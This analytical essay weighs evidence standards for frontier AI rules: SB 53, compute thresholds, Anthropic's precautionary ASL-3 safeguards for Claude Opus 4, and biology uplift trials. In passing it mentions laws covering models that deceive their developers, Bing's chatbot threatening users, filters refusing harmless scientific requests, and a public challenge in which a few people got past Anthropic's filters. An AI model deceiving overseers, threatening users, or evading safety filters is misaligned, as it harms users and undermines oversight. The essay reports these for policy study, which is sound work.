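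However, a lighter duty doesn't always need less evidence. If disclosure averted only 4 units of harm, its break-even probability would be 20%, twice that of the ban. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering a model with the government "practically negligible". This is plausible, but they don't measure it. Even a small A doesn't make the break-even probability low if B is also close to zero, as it would be unless someone read the reports and could act on them.

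The amendments that lightened SB 53 reduced both A and B. According to the Assembly committee, legislators dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also narrowed the definition of some critical safety incidents to those that cause harm. A developer now has to report only after someone has been hurt or a catastrophic harm has occurred, except when a model deceives its developer in a way that markedly raises the risk of catastrophe. The narrower definition spares developers a little paperwork, but the state may lose a great deal of evidence because near misses are likely to be more common than disasters. This change probably raised the break-even probability.

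### Dangerous models below the line

In July 2024, while California was debating SB 1047, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker published a critique of compute thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) recounts that she called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and argued that fixed thresholds were likely to fail. It also lists three ways a developer can make a model more capable without much more training compute: fine-tuning it, training it on the outputs of a stronger model, or letting it do more computation when it answers.

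Pistillo and Villalobos estimated how large these gaps are. They would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, which is about when it measurably improves general performance. Reusing an existing model can cut the training compute needed by a factor of up to about ten, so a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations might match one trained from scratch with 2 × 10^26. Using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each answer reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. These figures are rough because most of the underlying experiments weren't designed to measure such reductions.

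SB 53 closes the first gap by counting a developer's modifications to an earlier model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and then fine-tunes it with another 10%. The total is 1.045 × 10^26, above the Californian line. Under the executive order it was unclear whether the fine-tuning counted, and under Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% rule it wouldn't have. The other gaps are harder to close. SB 53 doesn't clearly cover the compute behind a separate model that served as a teacher, and it leaves out the computation used for answers. Users have to pay for that computation with every answer, which makes large-scale misuse expensive but would hardly deter someone who needed a few answers about a weapon.

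An early draft of SB 1047 covered any model trained with enough compute to be expected to perform as well as a 10^26-operation model from 2024. This compute threshold would have fallen automatically as algorithms improved, but a developer would have had to predict a model's performance before training to know whether the law applied. Legislators replaced it with a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from the working group that Li led with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, calls thresholds "imperfect but necessary" and recommends that lawmakers be able to replace the metric as well as the number.

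Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions. According to the Assembly committee, the department may propose criteria based on capabilities. But it must also prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before training starts. Compute meets all three criteria much better than capabilities do, so the review is more likely to change the number of operations than to replace compute as the metric.

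Any pressure to change the 10^26 threshold will probably be to raise it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and Crowell cites analysts who expect over 200 by 2030, up from a handful in 2026. This growth is less of a problem for California than the same growth above the European line, because the expensive duties apply only to companies with high revenue, and a company with ten such models still needs only one framework.

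Hooker's critique is strongest against a burdensome rule that relies on compute alone. A developer might redesign a training run to avoid a ban, but is unlikely to do so just to avoid publishing a report. In 2024, Heim and Koessler argued against treating capability and compute thresholds as alternatives, because the two can work together. SB 53 combines them by using compute to determine which companies it covers, then requiring those with enough revenue to set out their own capability thresholds.

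### How much evidence a legislature should require

The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which nearly 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early on limited evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in capabilities could leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the risk. In terms of the model, acting early risks A, and waiting risks a B that may be impossible to undo. The Assembly committee quotes the passage in its case for SB 53.

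Several opponents of early rules respond that nobody has shown the danger to be real. Casper and colleagues quote a letter to Newsom from Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress, who saw little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. They also quote Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who would depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks" of AI compared with other computer systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and call estimates of the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI meaningless, because there are no past data to check them against.

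Narayanan and Kapoor have a point about the formula, because if nobody can check p, an advocate of any rule can choose a p that justifies it. But leaving models unrestricted also relies on a judgement that p is below the break-even probability. The lack of data is a reason to distrust precise figures on both sides, but it doesn't settle which way a legislature should err.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both Californian bills, denied that the harms in SB 1047 were speculative. He told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that people are already trying to cause them and that the question is whether AI will make it easier. That is a question about marginal risk, which is what Casado wants the debate to focus on, but Wiener didn't say how large the risk is. The best evidence comes from experiments with the most capable models, and the developers control access to those. If a legislature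 has to understand the marginal risk before it can require any disclosure, it will need evidence held mostly by the companies that would have to disclose.

A high bar for evidence favours inaction by default, but how much this matters depends on the rule. A legislature that insists on being 90% sure a rule is needed before passing it acts as if an unnecessary rule did nine times as much harm as the lack of a necessary one. That might be reasonable for a rule that would close down much of an industry, but it is very hard to defend for a duty to publish test results.

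Opponents also worry about competition. The members of Congress warned of unintended consequences for American competitiveness, and if compliance has a fixed cost, early rules can entrench the largest companies. A duty that costs $2 million a year takes 0.4% of a company's revenue if that revenue is $500 million, and 20% if it is $10 million. The revenue test in SB 53 largely answers this objection by exempting smaller companies from the expensive duties. But it also means a start-up with rich investors and little revenue could train a model above the line without having to publish any risk assessment. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is consistent with the duties costing little for a company that already does much of this work, but also with a large company welcoming a burden on its rivals.

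Casper and colleagues argue against a high bar mainly because the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and much of their funding comes from the companies that regulation would affect. A good record can also be misleading when failures are rare. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine flights before it broke up in 1986. At the usual 95% confidence level, those nine successes alone are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% per flight.

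Casper and colleagues argue that industries have historically often called for more evidence in order to delay regulation. They place the letter from Lofgren and her colleagues beside a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 paper against climate action, and invite readers to guess which is which. The three are strikingly similar, but an industry has a reason to ask for more evidence whether or not its product is dangerous, so a legislature can learn almost nothing about p from the request. Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the danger turned out to be real. To learn how often such requests are mistaken, they would need to count the cases in which the danger did not turn out to be real.

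The California report uses tobacco differently. It emphasizes that the companies knew about the harm and hid it, and argues that AI developers likewise have the fullest information about the risks of their models. This comparison is more useful to a legislature than the general lesson about delay, which could support almost any rule, because it supports a specific remedy, a duty to disclose evidence that a company already has.

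Not all researchers who ask for evidence-based policy want to wait. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, including Li, wrote that "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues complain that five of the seventeen had company ties that the article didn't list. Bommasani and his co-authors later added a note that some of them had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. These ties are a good reason to read the article carefully, but they don't refute it. The two groups are close on the main point, since Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules.

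Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, wants policymakers to prioritize rigorous evidence and scientific consensus. He admits that both often emerge slowly, and he argues for pursuing them more aggressively. He proposes that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, borrow methods from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses a scale of likelihoods to report disagreement among its experts. A range for p would be more useful to a legislature than a verdict of "no consensus", because the legislature could compare it with a break-even probability. The climate panel reports about every five years, but an AI panel would have to work much faster, because training compute will grow at least a thousandfold in five years if it keeps growing four- to fivefold a year.

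### Disclosure as a way of obtaining evidence

If a legislature lacks the evidence for a strict rule, it can require developers to produce some. Suppose it thinks 10% of frontier models are dangerous and is considering a strict rule with A = 1 and B = 4. The break-even probability is 20%, so it should not impose the rule. Leaving every model alone has an expected loss of 0.4 per model.

Now suppose developers must publish results from tests with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. Of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous. The tests flag 70 of these, along with 90 of the 900 safe ones. The state should restrict the flagged models, of which nearly 44% are dangerous, but not the rest, of which fewer than 4% are. The remaining losses are 4 for each of the 30 dangerous models the tests missed and 1 for each of the 90 safe models the state restricted, which total 210, or 0.21 per model.

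Disclosure reduces the expected loss by 0.19 per model, or nearly half. It is worth requiring if it costs less than that, which is about a fifth of what the strict rule would cost a safe model. At a probability of 10%, the legislature can justify requiring disclosure but can't yet justify the strict rule. This reasoning applies the value of information to a law. A later section covers decision models in which a regulator also chooses how long to wait.

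If weak elicitation lowers sensitivity to 30%, the expected loss is 0.37, and disclosure is worth only 0.03 per model. Companies may have reasons not to search thoroughly for dangers. Casper and colleagues cite common legal advice to avoid writing dangers down, since the documents may later help a plaintiff. A duty to carry out and publish risk assessments counteracts this, but SB 53 sets no standard for their quality. Its prohibition on misleading statements also has limited force, since the $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. Protecting employees who report dangers may be more effective, because they know which tests the company did not run.

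Illinois's audits address part of this weakness. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes them as a move from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring proof that their processes work as intended. According to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, auditors will see unredacted documents and report on whether the developer substantially complied with the law's framework requirements. Auditors should therefore catch a company that didn't run a test it promised, but they won't necessarily catch a framework whose tests are too weak to find anything. They could confirm full compliance while sensitivity stays at 30%.

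It is less clear when a legislature that requires little evidence before acting would stop adding rules. Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that they think governments can adopt without first settling which risks are real. Each may be a small burden alone, but the burden grows as measures are added, and the later ones add less information. They respond to the worry that disclosure will lead to overreach by arguing that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers. The first years of the state laws don't fully support this. Illinois added its audits in July 2026, before California had to publish its first summary of reported incidents, which is due in January 2027. Audits also gather evidence, so this isn't overreach, but it shows that duties can grow before anyone has seen what the earlier ones produced.

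A duty to publish test results stops being worthwhile when no result could change a decision. In the example, this happens if the probability of danger is below about 3.4%, because even a flagged model would then be less than 20% likely to be dangerous. A legislature could therefore review the duties every few years and drop any whose reports had not changed a decision and could not plausibly have done so. SB 53 requires a yearly review of which developers it covers, but not of whether its duties are still worthwhile.

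## Anthropic's stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

SB 53 leaves large developers to set their own capability thresholds and to judge when a model has crossed one. Anthropic had to make such a judgement about its new model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, a few months before Newsom signed the law. The model had improved so much at biology that Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that it would help a novice make a weapon, though the company couldn't show that it would. Anthropic released Opus 4 under stricter safeguards without deciding whether the model needed them.

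### What Anthropic had to show

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASL). All its models before Claude Opus 4 had run under ASL-2, which includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests and protecting its weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 adds filters that check requests and answers in real time and block those that would help with a weapon. It also requires security that can keep out most criminal gangs and terrorist groups.

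Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines the ASL-3 threshold as a model's ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to "create/obtain and deploy" chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The company measures this help against the tools people had in 2023, so a new model doesn't look harmless merely because other recent models are just as dangerous.

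The company's wording isn't consistent. A footnote in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published with the model, describes help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" such weapons. A model that helped people obtain a weapon but not deploy it would cross the threshold worded with "or" but not the one worded with "and".

The policy puts the burden of proof on Anthropic. It must fully test a model when the model has improved by as much as a fourfold increase in training compute would bring, or after six months of other improvements. Anthropic must then show that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold, using testers who can draw out as much capability as a realistic attacker could. If it can't, it must "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that it may have to do this for a substantial period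 with models that are not demonstrably close to the threshold. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the evidence is good enough.

After launching Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to put its next most advanced model, which became Opus 4, under the stricter ASL-3 safeguards even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted the safeguards working before it needed them, and it expected to learn from running them. The test results were therefore unlikely to change the choice between ASL-2 and ASL-3 for Opus 4. Anthropic still needed the tests to determine whether Opus 4 required the even stricter ASL-4, and whether Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model launched alongside it, could stay at ASL-2.

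### The uplift trial

The most direct evidence came from a trial described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025). Groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans. Anthropic had set two limits for the trial based on its analysis of the threat: uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable, and uplift of five times or more would create significant additional risk.

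| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

The trial measured an uplift of 2.53 for Opus 4, which was nominally acceptable because it was below the lower limit of 2.8. Anthropic concluded that the result was too close to 2.8 to rule the threshold out, and the trial's small size supports that caution. With the control group averaging 25%, the Opus group would have reached the limit with an average of 70%, only seven points more than it scored. The control group was also so small that the uplift would have reached 2.8 if one person in it had scored 20 to 25 points lower.

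The ± figures give a rough probability that the true uplift exceeds 2.8, but it depends on what they represent, which Anthropic doesn't say. If they are 95% confidence intervals, the probability is about 36% for Opus 4 and 5% for Sonnet 4. If they are standard deviations, it is about 29% and 0.5%, and if they are standard errors, about 43% and 20%. These estimates assume that errors in the ratio follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and they use only evidence from the trial. In all three cases, the trial leaves much more doubt about whether uplift exceeds 2.8 for Opus 4 than for Sonnet 4.

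The upper limit is harder to make sense of. Ho and Berg (2025) ask in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* whether uplift of five times over a 25% baseline means a score of 125%. If scores cannot exceed 100%, the largest possible uplift was four times. Anthropic also gave the limit as a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it would have required a score of 105%. Unless the scale goes above 100%, this trial could show that the model was below the threshold but not that it had reached it.

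Every participant's plan in the trial contained critical failures, which suggests that none of them would have worked as written. But the models had improved since 2023, when an experiment with a similar design found no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without a language model, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). By 2025, the models made a clear difference to the written plans.

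### Knowledge tests and expert probing

Anthropic also gave the models automated tests of biological knowledge and skill. It had set a threshold for each test, but the results didn't agree.

| Test | Anthropic's limit | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Rule out below 50%, rule in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Rule out below 50%, rule in above 80% | 72% | 63.5% |
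| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| General laboratory biology | Human level on all four parts | Three parts | Close to human level |

Opus 4 passed the rule-in limit on one virology task and fell between the limits on the other. On the weapons questions, it did no better than Sonnet 4 and slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7, although Anthropic considers those scores unreliable because people graded the answers. The virology questions with images no longer separated the models, since even Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released under ASL-2, had beaten the experts on them.

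Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience also spent three days questioning the models about weapons development, in an exercise with no pass mark. They reported substantially more risk from Opus 4 in certain parts of the process, while Sonnet 4's improvements were too small to increase harm significantly. Both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers said Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tested before.

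Anthropic weighed this evidence by judgement, with no formula for comparing a score above the rule-in limit with a trial result on the acceptable side of another limit. This hardly mattered for Opus 4, because ASL-3 applied as long as Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

The judgement mattered more for Sonnet 4. Its uplift was well below 2.8, and the experts put it close to Sonnet 3.7. But its scores on both virology tasks were in the middle range, where Anthropic's scheme calls for more evaluation. Anthropic noted only that the model remained below the rule-in limit and treated that as a reason not to restrict it, even though it had restricted Opus 4 for lacking a clear rule-out. It had also run the trial on an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the one it released. It planned more testing but didn't expect the results to change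 its decision. Sonnet 4 may well have been safe enough for ASL-2, but the evidence was weaker than "ruled out" suggests.

### How large the loss has to be

Anthropic never stated a probability that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that nobody can yet base a numerical estimate of the risk on solid real-world statistics. The report also rejects extraordinarily restrictive measures whose costs are out of proportion to their benefits. Anthropic therefore weighs costs against benefits, but it doesn't publish the comparison.

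We can calculate how large B must be for "we cannot rule it out" to justify the safeguards:

| Probability that the model is dangerous | B must be more than |
|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 times A |
| 10% | 9 times A |
| 5% | 19 times A |
| 1% | 99 times A |

Being unable to rule out a danger is therefore not enough reason by itself to act. Nobody can rule out a one-in-a-million danger either, and acting on one would be justified only if B were about a million times A.

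The decisions on Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 together indicate the ratio of B to A that Anthropic was acting on. If uplift above 2.8 means danger and the ± figures are 95% intervals, the probability of danger was 36% for Opus 4 and 5% for Sonnet 4. Restricting Opus 4 then makes sense if B is more than 1.8 times A, and leaving Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 makes sense if B is less than about 20 times A. But a better written plan falls short of a working weapon, so the true probabilities may be lower. If they were a tenth as large, the same decisions would imply a ratio between about 27 and 210.

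The ratio of B to A can be modest even when the potential harm is catastrophic. Suppose the safeguards would cost $10 million a year if the model were safe. If it is dangerous, suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance each year of a $100 billion attack that the safeguards would have prevented. B is then $100 million, or ten times A, and the break-even probability is about 9%. If the chance is one in 10,000, A and B are equal and the break-even probability is 50%. These figures are invented, but they show that the choice depends as much on how many people would attempt an attack as on what the model can do.

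### What the safeguards cost and when they can come off

Some of the costs have little to do with users. Anthropic expects ASL-3 security to require roughly 5% to 10% of its employees to work on security and related tasks. The filters are language models, so running them takes extra computing power, which the company calls a "moderate" addition. If the next model needed ASL-3, Anthropic would have spent part of this money later anyway, so the main cost of acting early was starting sooner. What Anthropic learned in the meantime reduces A further.

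The filters can also block legitimate requests from scientists. Anthropic accepts that this is inevitable and expects it to affect a narrow range of traffic, but its launch documents give no rate for biology. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card, alignment and safety*, a review of a later system card, reports that Opus 4.1 refused 0.13% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects and Opus 4.5 refused 0.23%. These tests covered subjects as different as human trafficking and cybersecurity, so they don't show how often a virologist is refused. Even when the average is low, the rate can be high for the few people whose ordinary work resembles what the filters look for.

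Anthropic tries to reduce this drawback by exempting vetted organisations from some of the filtering. This is an intermediate option, like the vetted access described in the first section, and it makes the stricter standard easier to justify when the probability of danger is low. Someone could misuse an exemption, so the company continues to monitor exempt users.

Less sensitive filters block fewer scientists, but they can also reduce B because they prevent less of the harm. In a public challenge with an earlier version of the filters, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions, but only four did so on all eight. Anthropic estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours. For Opus 4, the company used smaller filters and aimed for fewer false alarms. It acknowledged that these filters might therefore be easier to defeat than the challenge results suggest.

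Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that it "may remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections" if it concludes that Opus 4 has not passed the threshold. It set no date for reaching that conclusion and named no test for it. To lift the safeguards, Anthropic would need evidence ruling out that the model has passed the threshold, which it had failed to obtain before the launch.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025. As a precaution, it treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's decision also put the burden of proof on the developer, but each company had defined its own threshold and chosen its own tests.

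### Who sets the line and judges the evidence

Anthropic wrote the threshold, chose the tests, set their limits and made the final decision. Deloitte graded the trial and external experts discussed the final results, but no outsider could overrule the company. Ho and Berg, who compared the biological tests of eight developers, point out that companies have an incentive to test too little or to understate what they find. They also found that Anthropic didn't explain where its limits of 2.8 times and five times came from, and that some of the missing details were unlikely to help an attacker.

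The company can also change the safeguards. Eight days before it launched Opus 4, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. A journalist made the general charge in an Obsolete article titled *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have sensibly corrected an impractical promise, but it reduced the company's obligations just before the standard first applied.

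The best reply to the charge of bias is that Anthropic decided against its immediate commercial interest. A company trying to avoid safeguards would probably not have discounted a trial result that fell within its own limit. Anthropic had also done more testing than most of its rivals. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers, lists such a trial only for Anthropic. The argument about commercial interest is much weaker for Sonnet 4, where the company's conclusion served that interest.

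### Whether written tests track real ability

A written plan leaves out much of what makes a weapon difficult to build. Sceptics emphasise the need for a well-equipped laboratory and for tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily write down. Anthropic concedes that text-based trials are substantially weaker proxies for real events, but it used limits similar to those from its threat analysis. This makes the test cautious if skill and equipment are serious obstacles.

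Anthropic had little laboratory evidence of its own. In a 2024 pilot, eight people followed basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well. This suggests that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many think, at least for simple procedures, though the sample was too small to show much either way. A larger independent trial, covered in the next section, has since tested novices in a real laboratory.

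Weak tests can still support the decision. According to Ho and Berg, a model that does badly on virology questions probably adds little danger, but a good result is highly ambiguous. Such tests have high sensitivity and low specificity. Suppose a test flags 95% of dangerous models but clears only 40% of safe ones, and the probability of danger starts at 10%. A low score lowers that probability to about 1.4%, while a high score raises it only to 15%. If the break-even probability is 5%, the company should release the model after a low score and restrict it after a high one, even though a high score is only weak evidence of danger.

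Ho and Berg conclude that existing tests don't provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They also think Anthropic was "largely justified" in applying ASL-3. These views are consistent because stricter safeguards can be justified when a danger hasn't been ruled out, even without strong evidence that it exists.

### Whether a precaution can end

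As models improve, they pass more of the easy tests, and those tests can no longer be used to rule out that a model has reached the threshold. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can never prove an upper bound on a model's capabilities, which makes ruling it out harder still. A company that applies safeguards whenever it can't rule out danger may therefore keep them indefinitely, even if the model isn't dangerous. It also has little reason to pay for a test that might justify lifting the safeguards, because by the time the results arrive it will probably have a more capable model that needs them.

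Anthropic's later testing fits this worry. In September 2025, Anthropic still described the safeguards on the Opus 4 family as precautionary. The *Claude 4.1 System Card*, published that August, had put tests for ruling out ASL-4 first and listed only additional automated tests for ASL-3. Another Anthropic system card lists an uplift trial aimed at ASL-4. The company had moved on to the ASL-4 threshold without settling whether Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 threshold.

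Whether that is a fault depends on the consequences of being wrong. If the filters cause little trouble and vetted scientists can avoid them, leaving them on is less of a burden than running a trial large enough to justify removing them. A permanent precaution is much harder to defend if it keeps a useful model off the market. With an expiry date, Anthropic would have to reconsider, but if the evidence were still inconclusive by then, release would follow by default. A better rule would require the company to state in advance which result would lower the probability enough, and to compare the effort of obtaining it with the benefit of removing the filters.

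### From ASL-3 to CB-1 and CB-2

Later models made the old question less pressing. After Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, its system cards used two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons and is close to the earlier ASL-3 threshold, while CB-2 covers novel weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the policy, describes CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The notes report that Claude Mythos Preview had "likely crossed" this threshold, partly because the model could save even experts substantial time.

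Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* card of June 2026 treats Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It calls the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and warns that without safeguards Mythos 5 can significantly help well-resourced attackers. A month later, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 the same way. "Treat as having" still describes how the company acts rather than what it has proved, so the CB-1 classification remains partly precautionary, like the 2025 decision on Claude Opus 4.

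Researchers can test for CB-1 by comparing how well novices do with and without the model. Testing for CB-2 means judging whether the model can replace or greatly speed up the work of leading specialists. There are few such specialists to compare it with, and nobody can safely check whether a design for a novel weapon would work. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, MCNAIR finds that Anthropic's assessment depends heavily on tests that people have to run. The newest automated CB-2 test that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026.

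The system card for Opus 4 had already shown how hard such tests are to interpret. One set of questions measured creative biology with harmless organisms. Its designers expected human experts to score about 10%, Sonnet 3.7 scored 41%, and Opus 4 scored 45%. Anthropic didn't know what score would signal danger, so it took the small difference between the models as weak evidence that Opus 4 was not much more dangerous. It also warned that this kind of comparison can miss a threshold being crossed, because every model in a series can pass if each is only slightly better than the last.

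Anthropic also revised the CB-2 threshold on 26 May 2026, shortly before it released Mythos 5. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old version covered models that could help moderately resourced teams backed by experts, while the new one covers models that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic considers this a clarification. But if the summary is right, the old wording comes close to describing the help that the company now says Mythos 5 can give. A model could plausibly cross the old threshold but not the new one.

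The revision matters less if the safeguards don't depend on the finding. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* reports that Anthropic introduced protections against both kinds of weapon, although it judged that the model had crossed only CB-1. The break-even rule supports that decision. If a novel weapon made B ten times as large and A stayed the same, a ratio of 19 would become 190, and the break-even probability would fall from 5% to about 0.5%. Anthropic calls its judgement that the model hasn't crossed CB-2 much less clear than before, so this judgement can hardly establish that the danger's probability is below 0.5%.

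## A laboratory trial of AI help for novices, and what another would be worth

Anthropic's uplift trial asked people to write plans, so it didn't measure how much AI would help them carry out the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices used harmless materials to attempt tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. So few people succeeded that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. Whether a larger trial is worth running depends on what people would do with the result.

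### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants, mostly undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them the methods, and they had to work out which materials they needed. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, without their safety filters.

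The trial had the controls and baselines called for in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Hong and colleagues registered their main comparison in advance, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. The Forum also helped pay for the trial and had a representative on the trial's advisory board. Its members sell AI models, so it might prefer a reassuring result, but the registration and blind judging left it little room to produce one.

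Four people in the AI group completed all three core tasks, the trial's main measure, compared with five in the internet group. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about 76% of the time. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant (unlikely to arise by chance) across all participants. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded and 55% of the internet group did. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps.

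Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that AI helps at all is about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered beforehand. The estimate is well below the 2.53 times that Anthropic measured for plans written with Claude Opus 4, though that figure compares plan scores rather than laboratory successes.

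AI helps novices far more with problems they can solve on a computer than with laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that people with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate on such computer problems as people with only the internet. Laboratory work also takes manual skills that are easier to learn by watching, and both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. For one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice.

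The uplift for a real attacker could be higher or lower than in the trial. An attacker might practise with the models for months or build better tools around them. Zhang and colleagues found that the models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so those novices weren't getting everything they could from the models. But an attacker would also have to obtain a laboratory and materials, which Hong and colleagues supplied, and combine the separate tasks into one project. The trial didn't measure whether AI helps with either.

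### What "no significant difference" leaves open

Statistical power is the probability that a trial will find a significant difference if there is a real one of a given size. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people in each group would have given them 90% power to detect that difference. The actual rates were far lower, so there were only nine successes to compare.

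Suppose that AI doubles the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. With groups of this size, the difference of 6.6 percentage points has a standard error of about 4.8 points. A test at the usual 5% level that looks for a difference in either direction needs about 1.96 standard errors, or 9.4 points. The trial had only about a 28% chance of producing a difference that large in AI's favour. For 80% power, each group would need

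7.85 × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) / 0.066² ≈ 320 people,

where 7.85 is the usual multiplier for 80% power at the 5% level. The whole trial would need about 640 people, more than four times as many as took part. Hong and colleagues looked only for an improvement, which takes somewhat less evidence, and calculated a power of 36% for a doubling of the odds of success and 73% for a tripling.

The nine successes are still informative. If AI makes no difference, each person who succeeds is about equally likely to come from either group. If AI doubles the success rate, about two-thirds of the successes should come from the AI group.

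| True effect of AI on the success rate | Chance that exactly 4 of 9 successes are in the AI group |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| 1.4 times | 18% |
| 2 times | 10% |
| 5 times | 0.7% |

The trial is therefore strong evidence against a fivefold uplift, weak evidence against a doubling and almost no evidence against the 1.4-fold uplift that the combined analysis suggests.

How the trial should affect a decision depends on the probability of danger beforehand. Suppose a model is dangerous if it doubles novices' success and safe if it has no effect, and that the probability of danger is 10% before the trial. A decision-maker who learned only that the difference was not significant should lower that probability to 7.6%. One who saw the counts should lower it to about 4%, since they are roughly two and a half times as likely if AI has no effect as if it doubles success. In the example of a company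 that wants to publish a model's weights, where B is 19 times A, the break-even probability is 5%, so the company could justify publishing if it saw the counts, but not if it knew only that the difference was not significant.

With one more success in the AI group, the probability would have been nearly 6%, and the company should have kept the model restricted. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, acknowledges that one or two lucky participants can swing the result. An irreversible decision shouldn't depend on one participant's luck, which is a good argument for a larger trial if the decision can wait.

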